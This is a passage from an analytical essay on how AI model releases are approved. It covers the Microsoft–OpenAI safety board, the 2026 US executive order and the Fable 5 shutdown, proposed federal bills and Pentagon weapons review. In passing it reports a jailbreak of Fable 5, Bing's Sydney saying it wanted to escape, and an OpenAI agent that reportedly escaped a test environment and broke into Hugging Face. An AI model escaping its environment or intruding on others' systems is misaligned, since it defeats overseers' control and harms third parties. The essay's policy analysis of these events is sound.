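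Staff from both companies prepared documents for the board on how they had identified, measured and managed the model's risks. The evidence included results from deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave and, "as appropriate", evaluations by outsiders. By October 2023 the board had reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4. Microsoft then reviewed each finished product separately, because a product can have safeguards that the model lacks.

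In its description, Microsoft does not name the board's members or say how many each company appointed or how they voted. It calls the process a review and does not say that a model needed the board's approval, but people at OpenAI seem to have thought approval was required. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #16*, quotes an April 2026 *New Yorker* investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. They refer to a "required safety review", and an OpenAI employee called the India test "the breach". It is unclear whether a contract required the review or the partners only had an understanding.

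The companies had agreed on a firm veto over mergers. Farrow and Marantz report that, as an earlier deal with Microsoft was closing, the OpenAI researcher Dario Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block any merger by OpenAI. According to Amodei, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, denied that the provision existed, and Amodei read it aloud to him. Altman does not remember this.

### The test in India

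Microsoft's account of the test changed over time. In February 2023 the *New York Times* published a conversation in which Bing's new chatbot called itself Sydney and told the columnist Kevin Roose that it wanted to escape the search engine and that it loved him. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India appeared to have used the chatbot months earlier. Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India in late 2020. That may well be true, but it leaves open which model the feature used by 2022.

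Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw later told the *New York Times* that the India tests had not involved GPT-4. According to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, Microsoft did not confirm that the tests had involved GPT-4 until after the *New Yorker* investigation appeared.

Microsoft has confirmed which model it used, but not whether it had the board's approval. The evidence that it lacked approval comes from people who were at OpenAI. Keach Hagey reported the missing approval in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2025, and Farrow and Marantz reported it again a year later, after more than 100 interviews. They quote Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher at the time, who said the breach "just was kind of completely ignored". The two reports may share some sources, so the second is weaker confirmation than an independent report would be.

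OpenAI's role is also unclear from the reports. Madhyamam Online summarises the *New Yorker* as reporting that OpenAI advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead anyway. Summarising Hagey's article, thezvi writes in *OpenAI #12* that Altman "allowed" Microsoft to launch the test without the board's approval. Both could be true if OpenAI's staff objected and Altman did not pursue the objection.

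The difference matters for designing a similar board. If OpenAI refused and Microsoft ignored the refusal, a technical lock that needed OpenAI's cooperation to open might have prevented the test. But if Altman was content to skip the review, OpenAI would probably have opened the lock. OpenAI's directors could then have stopped the test only if they had known about it.

The directors did not know about the test. Altman briefed them for many hours without mentioning it, according to the *New Yorker*. As one of them, Tasha McCauley, left the meeting, an employee took her aside and asked if she knew about the breach. Windows Central gives a similar version from the *Wall Street Journal*, in which an independent director heard about it from an employee after a board meeting that Altman had attended.

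### What the directors heard about approvals

The directors had a second reason to doubt what they were told about the safety board. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Hagey's reporting, Altman told them in winter 2022 that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one.

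Another dispute concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model. Hagey reported that Altman told Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, that the legal department had said the model did not need to go through the joint board. The company's top lawyer denied having said so. thezvi thinks that skipping the review was "not crazy" in itself, but that misreporting the lawyer's opinion was unacceptable. The thresholds did not determine which updates the board reviewed if a chief executive could decide informally that an update fell below them.

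Some of this came up in court in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose. Musk was an early funder of OpenAI and now owns a competitor. According to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*, Murati testified that Altman had said GPT-4 Turbo did not need the board's review. McCauley said in a recorded deposition, reported by Piedmont Exedra, that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

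These witnesses have interests of their own. Toner and McCauley voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023 and lost their seats when he returned. Murati now runs another AI company, but her evidence is harder to attribute to hostility because she also testified that she had wanted Altman to stay, according to The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos*. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that OpenAI responded to the suit by saying Musk mainly wanted to undermine a competitor. That may explain why he sued, but it does not rebut Murati's testimony.

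Musk's lawyer also asked David Schizer, Musk's paid expert on nonprofit governance, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a review and falsely told others that it needed none. Schizer said that directors could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that the jury sided with Altman and that Musk said he would appeal. The verdict does not settle what Altman said about the safety board, because the case was about OpenAI's change from a charity to a business.

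### Why the board did not stop the test

Microsoft could run the test alone because it already had the model, the servers and the search engine. OpenAI was in a similar position to Britain in 1945, when the Americans held the bombs and the aircraft. An objection from OpenAI would have given Microsoft a reason to stop, but it would not have physically prevented the test from continuing.

Both companies also had commercial reasons to avoid a quarrel. OpenAI needed Microsoft's money and computers. Emails that emerged at the trial, described by Big Technology, show that Microsoft acted partly out of fear of losing out to Amazon's cloud business. Either company would have risked the relationship and its own share of the revenue by blocking a launch.

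The board apparently never judged the India test, so the test is not evidence that these motives biased the board's judgement, although they might have. The shared interest may explain the aftermath better, since neither company gained by publicising the breach and no third party had a right to be told.

The test has a reasonable defence, since a trial in one country can reveal problems before a wider launch, and Microsoft lists gradual release among the safeguards for its chatbot. A full review may have seemed excessive for a small trial. But the companies could have dealt with this by giving standing consent to small trials, with a limit on the number of users and a duty to report what happened. According to Madhyamam Online, the people in the test didn't know they were using GPT-4, so they could not have judged the risk for themselves.

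Nobody has shown that the India test did serious harm. thezvi argues that it may have had permanent effects, because material about Sydney entered the data that developers use to train later models. That is possible, but the public launch in 2023 produced far more of this material and would have done so without the test.

A reporting rule might have helped more than a stricter voting rule. If the safety board had sent every decision directly to the directors of both companies, Toner could have checked the three enhancements without relying on Altman. Listing the models in use alongside the approvals would also have exposed the India test, provided that Microsoft reported it.

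### After the partnership changed

In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most work as well as people can (Microsoft, 2025). The panel would not decide whether a system was safe. Under the earlier terms, Microsoft had exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI achieved AGI, which gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute it. Willison, a software developer who has traced the history of the AGI clause, cites reporting on investor documents that had tied AGI to profits of about $100 billion.

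The panel would have decided when certain commercial rights ended. It had no say over deployment, and OpenAI could have released a very dangerous system without declaring it AGI. The arrangement shows that the two companies were willing to use independent judges when their financial interests conflicted, although they had relied on a board of their own for safety, where their interests were closer.

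Six months later, the panel had nothing left to verify. In April 2026 the companies made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive but kept the 2032 end date they had agreed in October, according to Microsoft (2026). OpenAI will make capped payments to Microsoft until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) takes this to mean that the AGI condition has gone, and The Decoder also reports that the companies dropped the clause. A declaration of AGI would therefore no longer change what either company owes the other.

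The Deployment Safety Board's current status is less clear, because neither company seems to have announced that the board has closed or that it still meets. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a process that requires one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. An advisory group inside OpenAI may examine these decisions, and a committee of directors of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity behind the company, oversees them. This process covers internal deployment, which the joint board's thresholds may not have covered, but the advisory group and the committee both belong to OpenAI.

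Even if the joint board survives, the new terms make a refusal by either partner less effective. OpenAI may now sell its products through any cloud company. If Microsoft refused to host one on safety grounds, OpenAI could offer it through Amazon, which planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and Microsoft would lose the sales. Microsoft also has a licence to OpenAI's models for years to come. The 2025 agreement attached "appropriate safety guardrails" to models developed after AGI, but that phrase leaves open who decides what is appropriate.

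### What the developer and the deployer each know

The best argument for joint approval by a developer and a deployer is that they know different things. According to Wang's *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026), the developer understands how it trained the model, what the model can do and how it might cause a catastrophe. The organisation that uses the model knows the local law, its contracts, its own procedures and the consequences of a mistake. Wang warns that a developer with the final say over each use would have "authority without consequence".

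Microsoft's chatbot supports part of this argument. Some of its safeguards, such as filters and a limit on exchanges per session, existed only in the product, so testing GPT-4 by itself could not have shown whether they worked. Conversely, a company that only bought access to a model might never learn what the model could do without such safeguards.

But deployers often learn how people will use a system only after deploying it. Microsoft reports that it tested the model with OpenAI and then tested the chatbot repeatedly before the limited launch in February 2023. Roose's conversation still took place within weeks. Microsoft could have learned about such behaviour earlier, since Semafor reported that early testers had complained about Sydney. A deployer can have useful evidence that doesn't reach the people who approve a launch, or doesn't change their minds.

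The deployer often does not know how the model will be used. When Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service, its customers design the final product, and Microsoft gives them documents about the model's limits. A hospital that builds a tool this way knows far more about its patients than Microsoft does. Requiring Microsoft's approval would add a second company without adding knowledge of the use, which was the reason for requiring a second approval.

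Dividing the work by expertise also means that each danger may get only one check. If only the developer can tell whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, and the deployer accepts its verdict, the deployer's approval adds no check on that danger. To provide a second check, the deployer would need the access and staff to run its own tests on the model.

Wang recommends dividing authority rather than requiring a joint decision. Developers would have strong authority over whether to release a dangerous capability, and deployers would have the final say over particular actions, because deployers answer for the results. This suits a bank that lets an AI system make payments. It is less convincing for an epidemic or a large cyberattack, where most of the victims would be customers of neither the developer nor the deployer. In the same 2023 statement, Microsoft went beyond the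 joint board and supported licensing for highly capable models, which would give a government regulator a part in the decision.

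## The United States government as second approver of AI releases in 2026

Microsoft's 2023 licensing proposal was one of several, and Congress passed none of them. Yet by mid-2026 the United States government was deciding when some frontier models could go on sale and who could use them. In June, ten days after President Donald Trump signed an order that disclaimed any compulsory licensing, the government made Anthropic withdraw its two newest models for nearly three weeks.

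### Licensing proposals and India's advisory

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to license developers. In April 2024 Mitt Romney and three other senators proposed requiring a licence before the largest models could be released. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the think tank CSIS, notes that OpenAI openly favoured licensing when Altman testified, and that the political mood later turned against regulation.

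President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, but let them release the models without waiting for a response. Donald Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office.

On 1 March 2024, India's technology ministry advised companies to get explicit permission before offering Indian users AI models that were unreliable or still being tested. The advisory set no test for models to pass and no deadline for a reply, so companies could not have known how to earn permission. After founders and investors objected, a minister said start-ups did not have to apply. On 15 March, the ministry issued a new version without the permission requirement.

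### Executive Order 14409

By the spring of 2026 frontier models could find serious flaws in software and exploit them without human help. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026), a legal commentary, says the administration changed its mind about overseeing new models because of this ability. It names Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations, as one of these models. When Anthropic wanted to give more organisations access, the White House refused, although no licensing law gave it authority over the decision.

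The government could already examine some models. According to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to federal testing in 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI later made similar agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department. CAISI could test a model under these agreements but could not stop its release.

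Trump was due to sign a new order on 21 May but postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects" of it. Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that he had taken calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders. Accounts differ about what he rejected. The Next Web describes a mandatory 90-day review. But *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a comparison of the two texts by the lobbying firm BGR, finds only two notable differences. The signed order cut the government's access from up to 90 days to up to 30, and it added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials whom the lead agencies must consult. If BGR is right, the May draft was voluntary, like the signed order.

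Trump signed the order on 2 June. The White House's published text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to design a voluntary framework. The NSA's director would use classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which were "covered frontier models". A developer could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government would choose together.

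The 30 days in the order come before the developer first shares the model with selected outsiders, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, although many summaries describe a review before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the model stays with those partners before it goes on general sale.

The order also gives the government no power to refuse a release. Section 3 denies any authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A developer that received an objection on the thirtieth day could still lawfully release its model, so on paper the order created a consultation process.

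### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Ten days later the Commerce Department used a different power, export control. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It suspended all access by foreign nationals to Fable 5, which was on public sale, and to Mythos 5, a more capable model. Fortune (2026) reports that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. The company reportedly had 90 minutes to comply, presumably too little time to sort its customers by nationality, and it shut off both models for everyone.

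The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The AI news site Transformer's article *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* adds that Amazon apparently reported the jailbreak, and that officials feared it would give unapproved users access to Fable's hacking abilities. An official told Axios that the administration had earlier tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

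The two sides then negotiated. On 26 June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. By then Anthropic had added safeguards against the jailbreak. DW reports that a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, seen by Reuters, listed the company's commitments, including finding and fixing security risks before others exploited them.

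According to Anthropic's notices, the controls lasted 18 days, and customers began to get Fable 5 back after 19. The directive came on 12 June, and a notice of 30 June, reproduced in Willison (2026), announced that the controls had been lifted and that access would start to return the next day. News reports give different lengths for the shutdown. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, put it at two weeks, while The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* gives roughly three.

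### GPT-5.6 and a framework nobody could read

The government treated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 differently that summer, approving its early customers one by one before OpenAI offered the model more widely. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes a two-week gated rollout. By early August about 100 organisations had approved access, and the government had not published the criteria for choosing them. During the rollout a customer could use the model only if OpenAI and the government both agreed, which was two-party authorisation in practice, although the order had not provided for it.

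The framework was due on 1 August. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a 27 July report that the White House had shared a draft with the leading developers and was receiving their comments. The White House then said it would keep the framework secret. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists basic points that remained unclear, including which models it covered and who had access to it. The leading developers had therefore commented on rules that their customers and smaller competitors could not see.

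The public also learned less about the tests. De Mooy writes that, days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments.

### How the government's approval worked

No law about releasing AI models supported any of this. De Mooy explains that an executive order cannot impose new duties on companies unless Congress has already granted that power. Export controls are based on a statute, but their purpose is to prevent foreign access to sensitive technology. Greenberg Traurig knows of no earlier case in which the United States used them on national security grounds against a particular frontier model.

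Transformer argues that the government wanted Fable 5 off the market for Americans too, and chose export controls knowing that Anthropic could comply only by cutting everyone off. The official who spoke to Axios said the model had to stay "locked down" until the government had strengthened the defences of its national security agencies, which might take a few weeks. That reason fits Transformer's reading, because an American hacker would threaten those agencies as much as a foreign one would.

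The directive could work because Anthropic had kept the weights and could switch the models off. It came after Fable 5 was on sale, so the government was acting like a bank supervisor freezing a product. With GPT-5.6, the government gave its consent before launch. Developers had good reason to prefer this, because a delayed launch disrupts fewer customers than a sudden withdrawal.

The Commerce Department issued the June directive that stopped Fable 5, although the order gives it only a consulting role in the official review, which the Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead. The order does not require the agencies to reach a common decision, and one agency's approval does not bind the others, so a developer could satisfy the NSA and still receive a directive from Commerce. An AI developer dealing with several agencies faced a problem similar to the one in Bosnia, where an officer at any level of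 the UN could stop a request for air support.

The government's tests were also narrow. The classified benchmark measures only hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking might not be covered. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for legislators, notes that the order does not settle who will do the technical work or pay for it. It also warns that storing sensitive details of many models on federal systems could attract attackers, which fits Sagan's point that adding a guard may make theft easier.

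No formal test seems to have preceded the June directive, which is partly why Transformer calls the decision arbitrary. But Amazon's report was separate evidence from a party that had not built the model, and it led Anthropic to add safeguards. A second approver would be less useful if it ignored such reports because they came from outside its own testing programme. The weakness was that nobody had said in advance how serious a jailbreak had to be to justify a shutdown.

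The review did not cover internal deployment, because the 30 days began only when a developer was preparing to share a model. This gap became important in July, when the software platform Hugging Face disclosed that an intruder had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI admitted that the intruder was one of its own AI agents. According to Lau and colleagues, the agent had escaped from a test environment, and one of the two models it ran on was an unreleased prototype.

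A developer that disagreed with the government had nowhere obvious to appeal. By its terms, the order creates no rights enforceable against the United States. Anthropic could presumably have challenged the June directive in court, but the letter contained no specifics to dispute, and a full hearing might have taken longer than the shutdown did. De Mooy notes that regulated companies, including those subject to export controls, normally get a written explanation and can appeal to another authority.

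It is harder to judge how freely the developers consented. Mondaq warned that the voluntary review might prove close to compulsory, because a company that stayed out would risk national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. Anthropic's experience supports the warning. The company declined a request to pause its models and then lost the use of them. Its two newest products were off the market when it promised to cooperate on security. De Mooy thinks developers probably decided that resisting would hurt them more than complying.

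But OpenAI may have accepted the limits on GPT-5.6 willingly, so compliance alone does not prove that it was under pressure. It had called for compulsory testing before release on the day Trump signed the order, and Anthropic had praised the order.

### Arguments about the government's veto

Few of those involved reject a government veto in principle. Transformer holds that private companies should not decide what risks society bears. Anthropic took a similar view within four days of losing its models. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the government should be able "to block unsafe deployments" through a process that Congress has set out in law and that rests on technical facts. In MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, Senator Adam Schiff argues that voluntary safeguards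 are hard to sustain because companies that put safety first risk falling behind their competitors.

The companies also have commercial reasons to favour a veto. The Decoder suggests that compulsory reviews would suit large, well-funded developers and could keep cheaper Chinese open-weight models out of the American market. These interests are a reason to scrutinise any rules a developer proposes, but they do not make the safety argument wrong.

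De Mooy accepts that some review is reasonable but objects to the secrecy. When officials apply unpublished criteria, outcomes may depend on relationships and politics. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models, and Transformer found it hard to tell whether safety concerns or hostility motivated the June directive. The evidence for retaliation is circumstantial. Officials could cite a jailbreak, and they lifted the controls after Anthropic responded to it. Still, a published threshold would have let outsiders check whether the government was treating Anthropic like any other developer.

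Favouritism in the list of approved customers seems a more lasting danger. A bank on the list can use a new model to find flaws in its systems weeks before a smaller bank can. De Mooy fears that researchers, small firms and civil society groups will never have the standing to negotiate for a place.

Some secrecy is easy to defend, since a published hacking test would help developers train models to pass it and might help attackers. De Mooy points to export rules, which have long combined public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, with classified methods of assessment. The government could likewise announce which kinds of ability trigger a review and keep the tests secret. De Mooy also wants the government to end each review with written reasons and one of five outcomes, ranging from permission to proceed to restriction under a named law.

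Supporters of delay argue that a few weeks' head start lets trusted organisations repair their systems before criminals get the same tool. The order follows this logic by giving agencies 30 days to prioritise defending government networks and by creating a clearinghouse to coordinate repairs to vulnerable software. The GPT-5.6 rollout also fits the argument well, because approved organisations could use the model while others waited.

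The Fable 5 shutdown fits it badly. For the first two weeks, the directive kept both models from defenders as well as attackers. The government then readmitted selected American users, which suggests that it recognised the problem. It is also unclear whether federal systems were much safer on 30 June than on 12 June. The known changes were Anthropic's new safeguards and its promises to the government.

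Much of the harm fell on customers. De Mooy writes that hospitals, banks and universities that had built tools on Anthropic's models discovered that a government decision could cut off a critical supplier without warning. The rule made no exception for allies, so customers in allied countries lost access. Anthropic's foreign employees also lost access, including some who may have been best placed to fix the jailbreak. Conner asks whether the secret framework also prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. If it does, an ally that wanted to test an American model for itself would need the US government's consent.

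The government also had something to lose by refusing a release. Trump said he had dropped the May draft because it "could dull America's edge" in AI, so fear of foreign rivals had shortened the review before it began.

### Three bills before Congress

Three bills would give the government's role a legal basis. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them as they stood on 4 December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The bills differ on who would test the models and whether developers would have to wait for approval.

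| Bill | Who tests the model | What the government decides |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Independent organisations | Whether to block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Whether to approve each release |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the company | Whether the model meets federal standards, and whether to block it |

Only the MONITOR Act, which Schiff introduced on 3 December, plainly requires two-party authorisation. An advanced model would need a licence before release, so its developer could not release it if the government did not respond. Hashim and colleagues remark that the requirement would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

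Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). The government's main power in the July version was that the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). Otherwise the company could carry on. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. The revised bill still sets no binding federal safety standards, which would leave officials with little to measure a model against when deciding whether to block it.

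Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy are preparing the SAFE AI Act. Maloy is a Republican, and Hashim and colleagues describe the bill as the only bipartisan one of the three. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before both internal and external deployment, a requirement that could have covered OpenAI's prototype. CAISI could also require developers to keep a set level of human oversight and to limit how fast their models' abilities grow. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. If the Secretary did nothing, a model that met the standards could apparently go ahead.

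The difference between these defaults would matter most if the regulator were short of staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's proposal for compulsory testing, observes that such a requirement is only as binding as CAISI's capacity allows. An overworked regulator would delay safe models under the MONITOR Act, harming developers and their customers, and would miss dangerous models under the FRONTIER Act.

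Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a fourth bill, the American AI Security Act, on 10 November. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the NSA would have 30 days to review a model, with one possible 30-day extension, and the developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deployment. But the developer could deploy the model anyway if the government missed the deadline. De Mooy recommends a similar default to protect developers from reviews that never end. Such a default would also let a president who disliked the law weaken it by leaving the reviewers' posts empty.

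Government evaluators do not depend on a developer for their income. The other two bills would use outside organisations, whose independence would depend largely on who hires and pays them. Anthropic showed legislators a draft bill in the autumn. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), it would let developers pay their own evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Arthur Andersen's fee from Enron formally met the same condition, but an evaluator still has a reason to be lenient if it hopes to be hired again the next year.

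Anthropic's draft would also narrow the government's veto. Officials could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Under such a law, the Commerce Department would have had to show in June that the jailbreak could lead to a cyberattack on that scale. The narrower veto would protect companies from arbitrary shutdowns, but it would also make the government wait until a danger was imminent, which is too late for open-weight models.

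Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since gone further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that on 30 November he proposed compulsory risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, and government authority to block models deemed unsafe.

Congress has also considered letting the government shut down AI systems after release. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful system after an incident, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for refusing. The bill was a response to the Hugging Face break-in but might not have covered it, because the bill applies to systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured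 testing. The break-in began in a test and involved an unreleased model.

All three main bills would leave stronger state laws in force, which is a recent change. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would have let the federal government block models and would have overridden state AI laws. Under the newer bills, a developer with federal approval might still have to satisfy a stricter rule in California.

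None of the three is close to taking effect. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors were still asking for comments on an outline in late November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of it would take effect only 18 months after becoming law. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, routine testing would not begin until mid-2028.

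Trump could also veto any of them. Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need many Republican votes. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) suggests that some sceptical Republicans might help, but reports that Trump resists anything that could hold the industry back.

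Trump prefers what he calls self-policing. On 29 September he and the heads of six companies signed a one-page accord, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as a voluntary promise to adopt internal controls and outside audits. At a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month, and to aim for a board committee to review their compliance by 31 January 2027 (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)). The auditors will monitor model safety, but the published commitments give them no power to stop a release.

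## Military use of AI: the consent of the supplier and of senior officials

A few months before the United States government withheld its consent from Anthropic in the Fable 5 shutdown, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on using Claude for all lawful purposes, named the company a supply-chain risk and began replacing it. The Pentagon also requires the joint consent of several senior officials for certain autonomous weapons, before formal development starts and again before the military puts them into service.

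### Approval inside the Pentagon

The Department of Defense's rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. The 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, defines an autonomous weapon as one that can choose and attack targets by itself once activated. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has chosen. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop".

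Three officials must approve at each stage, after verifying a list of conditions:

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Research and Engineering; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
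| Human control | The design lets commanders and operators use "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Demonstrations have shown that they can |
| Failures | The design makes failures less likely and less harmful | Safeguards and monitoring are in place |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
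| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A legal review is complete |

A weapon can't go ahead until all three officials approve it. They have different expertise, so they may not all miss the same problem. But they all work for the same Secretary of Defense, which makes the rule closer to a two-person rule with a third person added than to two-party authorisation.

Many weapons do not need these officials' approval. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, and so are supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles, if they target equipment and not people. Weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment are also exempt. The directive as a whole does not apply to cyber weapons or to anything that is not a weapon system.

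Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes the Altius, a drone that can carry out an entire mission by itself. According to a 2023 interview with its manufacturer's chief executive, an operator still decides whether to attack. Letting the drone make that decision would require senior approval, even if the hardware stayed the same.

Software that recommends targets is harder to classify. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. Otherwise a general-purpose model such as Claude could influence an officer's choice of targets without the three officials having reviewed the model.

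The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the whole review "in cases of urgent military need". Any of the four officials who take part in the reviews may request a waiver, so one of them could try to bypass a colleague's refusal this way. The directive does not define urgent need or specify when a waiver expires. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the waiver a significant loophole. It also quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review.

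That record provides little public evidence of how the three officials behave when they review a weapon that commanders want. It does not show that the Pentagon was evading the rule, because the review does not cover early research and field experiments, and Breaking Defense (2023) reported that even the most advanced autonomous weapons programmes were still at that stage.

### Pressure to approve faster

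The directive did not change in 2025, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) still described the 2023 requirements in March 2026. On 5 June President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. His order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but does not say whether the senior review is one of them. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version.

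Other military guidance has moved towards more autonomy. In April the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets, which now envisages systems where AI initiates actions and humans monitor them, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official replied that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders make every decision.

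In September, a memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth changed how officials approve defences against drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, an official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a joint task force. If an official does not reply within 30 days, the requester must tell Hegseth's office. An unanswered request is still not approved, but refusing one now draws more attention than approving it. An update to Directive 3000.09 could have the same effect without removing anyone's veto.

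The reviewers also depend on offices that may be short of staff. Both reviews cover whether a weapon's AI fits the department's principles for responsible AI. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarises an October report by Congress's auditors, who found that the office helping to teach those principles had filled only three of its ten posts. Of ten officials working on military AI projects, three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their system once it was in use.

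### Anthropic's two restrictions

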